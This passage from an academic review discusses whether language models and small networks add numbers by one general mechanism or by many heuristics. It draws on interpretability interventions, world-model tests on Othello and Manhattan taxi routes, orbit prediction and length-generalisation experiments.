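### One mechanism or many detectors

The rival accounts often describe the same neurons. For example, a neuron might respond when a sum leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic that favours answers such as 4, 9 and 14. In the circular account, it is one of several neurons that together represent the sum's position on a circle of the five possible remainders. If so, it should also slightly favour answers with a remainder of 3 or 0, which are next to 4 on the circle, and disfavour those with a remainder of 1 or 2. There would be no reason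 to expect this pattern if the neuron were an independent heuristic.

The method researchers use influences how they describe the computation. A transcoder is trained to keep most of its features inactive at any moment, which probably encourages it to divide a circle into narrow arcs, while researchers who fit waves will describe the same activity as waves. Anthropic's companion paper acknowledges that its features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation, and treats the helix as largely compatible with its findings. But it also reports important features for sums that begin with certain digits, such as 95, which waves with these periods do not describe.

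An ordinary neuron cannot detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, which helps to explain why both teams found intermediate steps. Suppose a neuron adds one contribution from each number and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must activate it too, even though neither sums to 5. The model can get round this with features for particular pairs of digits, as Claude appears to, or with waves that later neurons combine. Llama's gated neurons can also multiply.

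Four interventions could help to separate the two readings:

| Intervention | If the neurons form one periodic mechanism | If they are separate detectors | Done in a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the periodic components, then remove only those | Answers survive, then fail | Many answers depend on what is left out | In part, by Zhou and colleagues and by Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Set the circles for the sum to a new value | The answer changes to match, for every sum | The change works for some sums only | Yes in Llama-3.1-8B, with enlarged circles |
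| Move one input halfway between two numbers | Two neighbouring answers tie, whatever the other input is | No regular pattern | Not in these studies |
| Retrain the model so that 6 + 9 ends in 4 | Other digit pairs change too | Only sums with that pair change | Not in these studies |

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) carried out both halves of the first test on small networks trained on modular arithmetic, with clearer results than any for a language model. Keeping only five periodic components of the MLP's activity preserved the networks' performance, and removing them lowered accuracy by at least 96 percentage points.

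As in modular addition, changing the finished sum cannot show whether the model used a rule or a lookup table. Moving an input halfway tests how the model produces the sum, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate.

Whether a model is systematic by Davies's standard depends on the pattern being considered. Claude's "6 plus 9" feature is a causal common factor for sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9, whether they occur in an equation or a citation. If every pair of digits has its own feature, the last-digit path resembles Evans's list, with a separate entry for each of the 100 combinations. But if the circular account of Llama is right, one group of neurons handles all the combinations, and Llama is systematic relative to last digits in general.

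For addition as a whole, a size estimate and a set of remainders can each contribute to every sum, as the five frequency components do in modular addition. Unlike those components, each of these parts would be inadequate alone even if it worked perfectly, because neither a last digit nor a rough size determines a sum. They are heuristics by Sasaki and colleagues' definition, although each may follow a general rule of its own.

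The case for meeting the standard is strongest for Llama-3.1-8B, because the same small group of neurons supports several kinds of addition and changes to the model's circular representations of numbers have predictable effects. This evidence mostly covers addition of numbers up to 100. Whether the model meets the standard for longer numbers depends on whether one mechanism handles the carries.

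## What behaviour on unusual inputs adds

Researchers can test a network on longer numbers than those in its training data and count its mistakes without knowing anything about its internal workings. If it fails on cases that a rule covers, it does not apply that rule reliably across the whole domain. Correct answers don't prove that it uses the rule, because any finite set of them fits many rules.

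The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated this in 1982 with an invented operation called quus, which *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* applies to language models. If x and y are both below 57, x quus y is their sum. Otherwise, it is 5. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has given answers that fit quus as well as they fit addition. Asking for 68 + 57 would distinguish the two, but another version of quus could differ from addition only from a million onwards.

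A test can also be too easy. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random without tracking the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

### Different routes to the same place

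Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter measures. The first checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state, such as the same Othello board. The second takes two sequences that lead to different states, finds continuations that are legal after only one of them, and checks whether the model makes the same distinction. A model counts as allowing a move if it gives the move a probability of at least 1%.

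They tested two versions of OthelloGPT, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. They also trained transformers on routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan, based on taxi records. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes in simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

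The team then forced the models off course by replacing their choices with random legal moves, with a fixed probability at each step. The destination could still be reached after every taxi detour.

| Training data | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart | Valid games or routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
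| Othello, championship games | 0% | 27% | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Taxi, simulated traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Without detours, the shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of journeys it had not seen in training. Its training routes averaged nearly 40 steps, so if each step had a 1% chance of a detour, about a third of routes that long would include at least one. At that rate, the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that most detours led to an invalid route.

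The championship model's scores understate how well it learned the rules. Tournament players avoid bad moves, so a model that imitates them should give some legal moves a probability below 1%. The detour test is fairer because it accepts any legal move, but the model still failed it. The two versions had performed similarly on older tests, which checked whether the next move was legal and whether a probe could recover the board. The evidence that an internal board controls OthelloGPT's moves therefore may not extend to the version trained on championship games.

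The random-walk taxi model shows that the first measure can be too strict. The model failed it for half of all states, yet 97% of its routes were valid even when random turns replaced half of its choices. The team generated 30 continuations after one sequence and counted a failure if even a single move in them had a probability below 1% after the other sequence.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Another way to look for a rule is to see whether a model can use it for a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

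Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance. The team trained the model further to predict this force, then used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong, and some did not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, so the team also gave the model two true force values from each test system, leaving only the way force changes with distance to be inferred.

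Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had learned separate heuristics for separate tasks. They also tested three large language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, and got mostly poor predictions of force. They used only five solar systems in that test and did not tell the models that the numbers were forces.

However, a model can lack Newton's law and still have a general rule. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and fitting an ellipse to a planet's past positions is enough to predict its orbit. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found signs that transformers can learn to fit ellipses in this way. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues trained new models on exact coordinates,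 with some noise to make long predictions more stable. When a model could use 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. When it could use only two, the reverse was true. The models with more positions also made more accurate predictions.

Probes cannot show that either model used these quantities. For the model limited to two positions, a probe could recover much of the force from the two inputs and the model's prediction, however the model made that prediction, because a planet's acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of three successive positions. Both models were also new and had a simpler task, so we still don't know whether the original transformer had fitted ellipses.

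Vafa's team got mixed results for Othello. They trained transformers to judge from a list of moves which colour had more discs. Training them on Othello games first raised accuracy from 75% to 96%, so the models could reuse some of what they had learned. But when the team gave boards arbitrary labels, a model trained on games was no more consistent than an untrained one at giving the same label to different move orders that led to the same board.

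### Longer numbers

The column method of addition works for numbers of any length. In experiments from October 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation* further trained existing language models on addition, then tested them on numbers slightly longer than those in the training data. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
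|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 92% | 73% | 34% |

The column labels mark which digits belong together but don't help with carrying. Because the labels improved accuracy so much, part of the original failure probably came from misaligning the digits. A test on longer numbers therefore measures both the ability to handle a longer string and the ability to add. All three models are also small by current standards.

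*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that ordinary transformers still struggle with longer binary sums unless the input marks each digit's position. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that earlier transformers with such aids could handle numbers two to three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy.

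Models that learn the individual steps of a procedure can generalise much further. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), an LSTM and Mamba, a newer recurrent network, learned addition from demonstrations with five-digit numbers and then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. They wrote out their steps and used an external tool. Without the written steps or the tool, they barely generalised to longer numbers.

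*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Several models that learned step by step from numbers of at most three digits could add 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. Adding two numbers of 5,000 nines takes about 50 million steps, so even one error per million steps would produce about 50 errors. As the quus example shows, such a result cannot prove that a model would be right at every length, but it makes it very unlikely that the model relies on separate heuristics for particular sizes of number.

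### One pass or many written steps

An ordinary transformer language model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites a proof that many step-by-step problems are too hard for a single pass. Each token the model writes allows another pass, which can use the results of earlier ones.

A model can therefore carry out a general procedure in text even if each pass relies on heuristics. To add 445 and 555 by the column method, it can write that 5 + 5 is 10, put down 0 and carry 1, then do the same for the next column. Each step adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so a lookup table or a bundle of heuristics could cover all 200 possible cases, while the text records the carry. If the same mechanism handled every column, it would be a causal common factor for sums of any length that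 fits in the text, even though no single pass adds the whole numbers.

Writing out every step does not guarantee that a model will apply a rule reliably to longer inputs. *Rethinking Evaluation* describes an experiment in which models received an explicit rule for adding column by column and had to write out each step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to 0%. If the chance of error at each step had stayed the same, accuracy on the longer sums would have been about 48% and 25%, so each step seems to have become less reliable as the numbers got longer. Of the 90 five-digit sums that Qwen3-32B got right, only 24 had correct written steps throughout. The model often reached the right answer in some other way, so its written steps were a poor guide to its method.

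The distinction matters for Nikankin and colleagues' suggestion that improving mathematical ability "may require fundamental changes to training and architectures", rather than adjustments to the activations of finished models. Their evidence came only from single-token answers. In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants have to write proofs, so these scores are little evidence of how a system adds two numbers in a single pass.

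They do show that AI can excel at mathematics, and evidence suggests that some improvements need no new architecture. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment in which the same model did better on hard mathematics when it could write more before answering. Developers have also added a training stage that rewards correct answers after long written reasoning. If that stage counts as a fundamental change, Nikankin and colleagues may be right about training. Their suggestion about architecture now looks doubtful for mathematics in general but remains open for arithmetic done in a single pass.

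### Holding a rule and still making mistakes

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a model that occasionally answers that 2 + 2 is 5 has not understood addition at all, because a child who understands addition doesn't make such mistakes.

The usual reply uses Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the knowledge behind an ability, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A person who knows how to add can still make a mistake in a 35-digit sum. Neural networks can also have a rule that their answers do not yet reflect, as when leftover memorisation interfered with the half-trained modular-addition network.

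Interference is one of three reasons Millière and Rathkopf give for why a competent model might fail. Another is that the test makes extra demands. In the comparison of people and language models on nested sentences, the people had instructions and practice, but the models had neither. When Andrew Lampinen later put a few examples in the prompt, large language models did as well as people or better, even with deeper nesting.

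The third reason is too little computation. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) attribute people's trouble with nested sentences to limited working memory, but see no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current language models handle them. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat part of its computation before answering. It was given a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". This shows that extra computation can correct an error, although the example isn't a nested sentence. It doesn't show that the model had a suitable rule from the start, since the extra steps may have supplied what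 was missing.

Without further evidence, the competence reply can excuse any failure. Someone could describe a network that computes quus as one that adds but makes a performance error whenever a number reaches 57. Behaviour offers a partial check, because occasional slips should look random. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk taxi model's routes, then did the same for correct routes with random errors at the same rate. The map from the correct routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, while the model's map had streets running in impossible directions. Its errors were therefore not just random slips by a system with an accurate map. However, a consistent obstacle could also produce errors with a pattern, so the reply needs three kinds of internal evidence:

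- **The rule's mechanism gives the right result even when the final answer is wrong.** In the LSTM, the long-range units almost always stored the correct number when the network chose the wrong verb form.
- **Something identifiable keeps that result from determining the answer.** In the LSTM, the suspected cause is the short-range units.
- **Removing the obstacle corrects the errors, and researchers do not supply the answers.** In the half-trained modular-addition network, deleting everything except the key frequencies improved accuracy on new pairs.

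The evidence on ordinary arithmetic in language models falls short of this. When Llama3-8B makes mistakes, the slightly weaker support for the right answer could mean either that heuristics failed or that a general adder had too little influence. Du and colleagues supplied the right digit themselves, so their corrections do not show that the model had already computed it.
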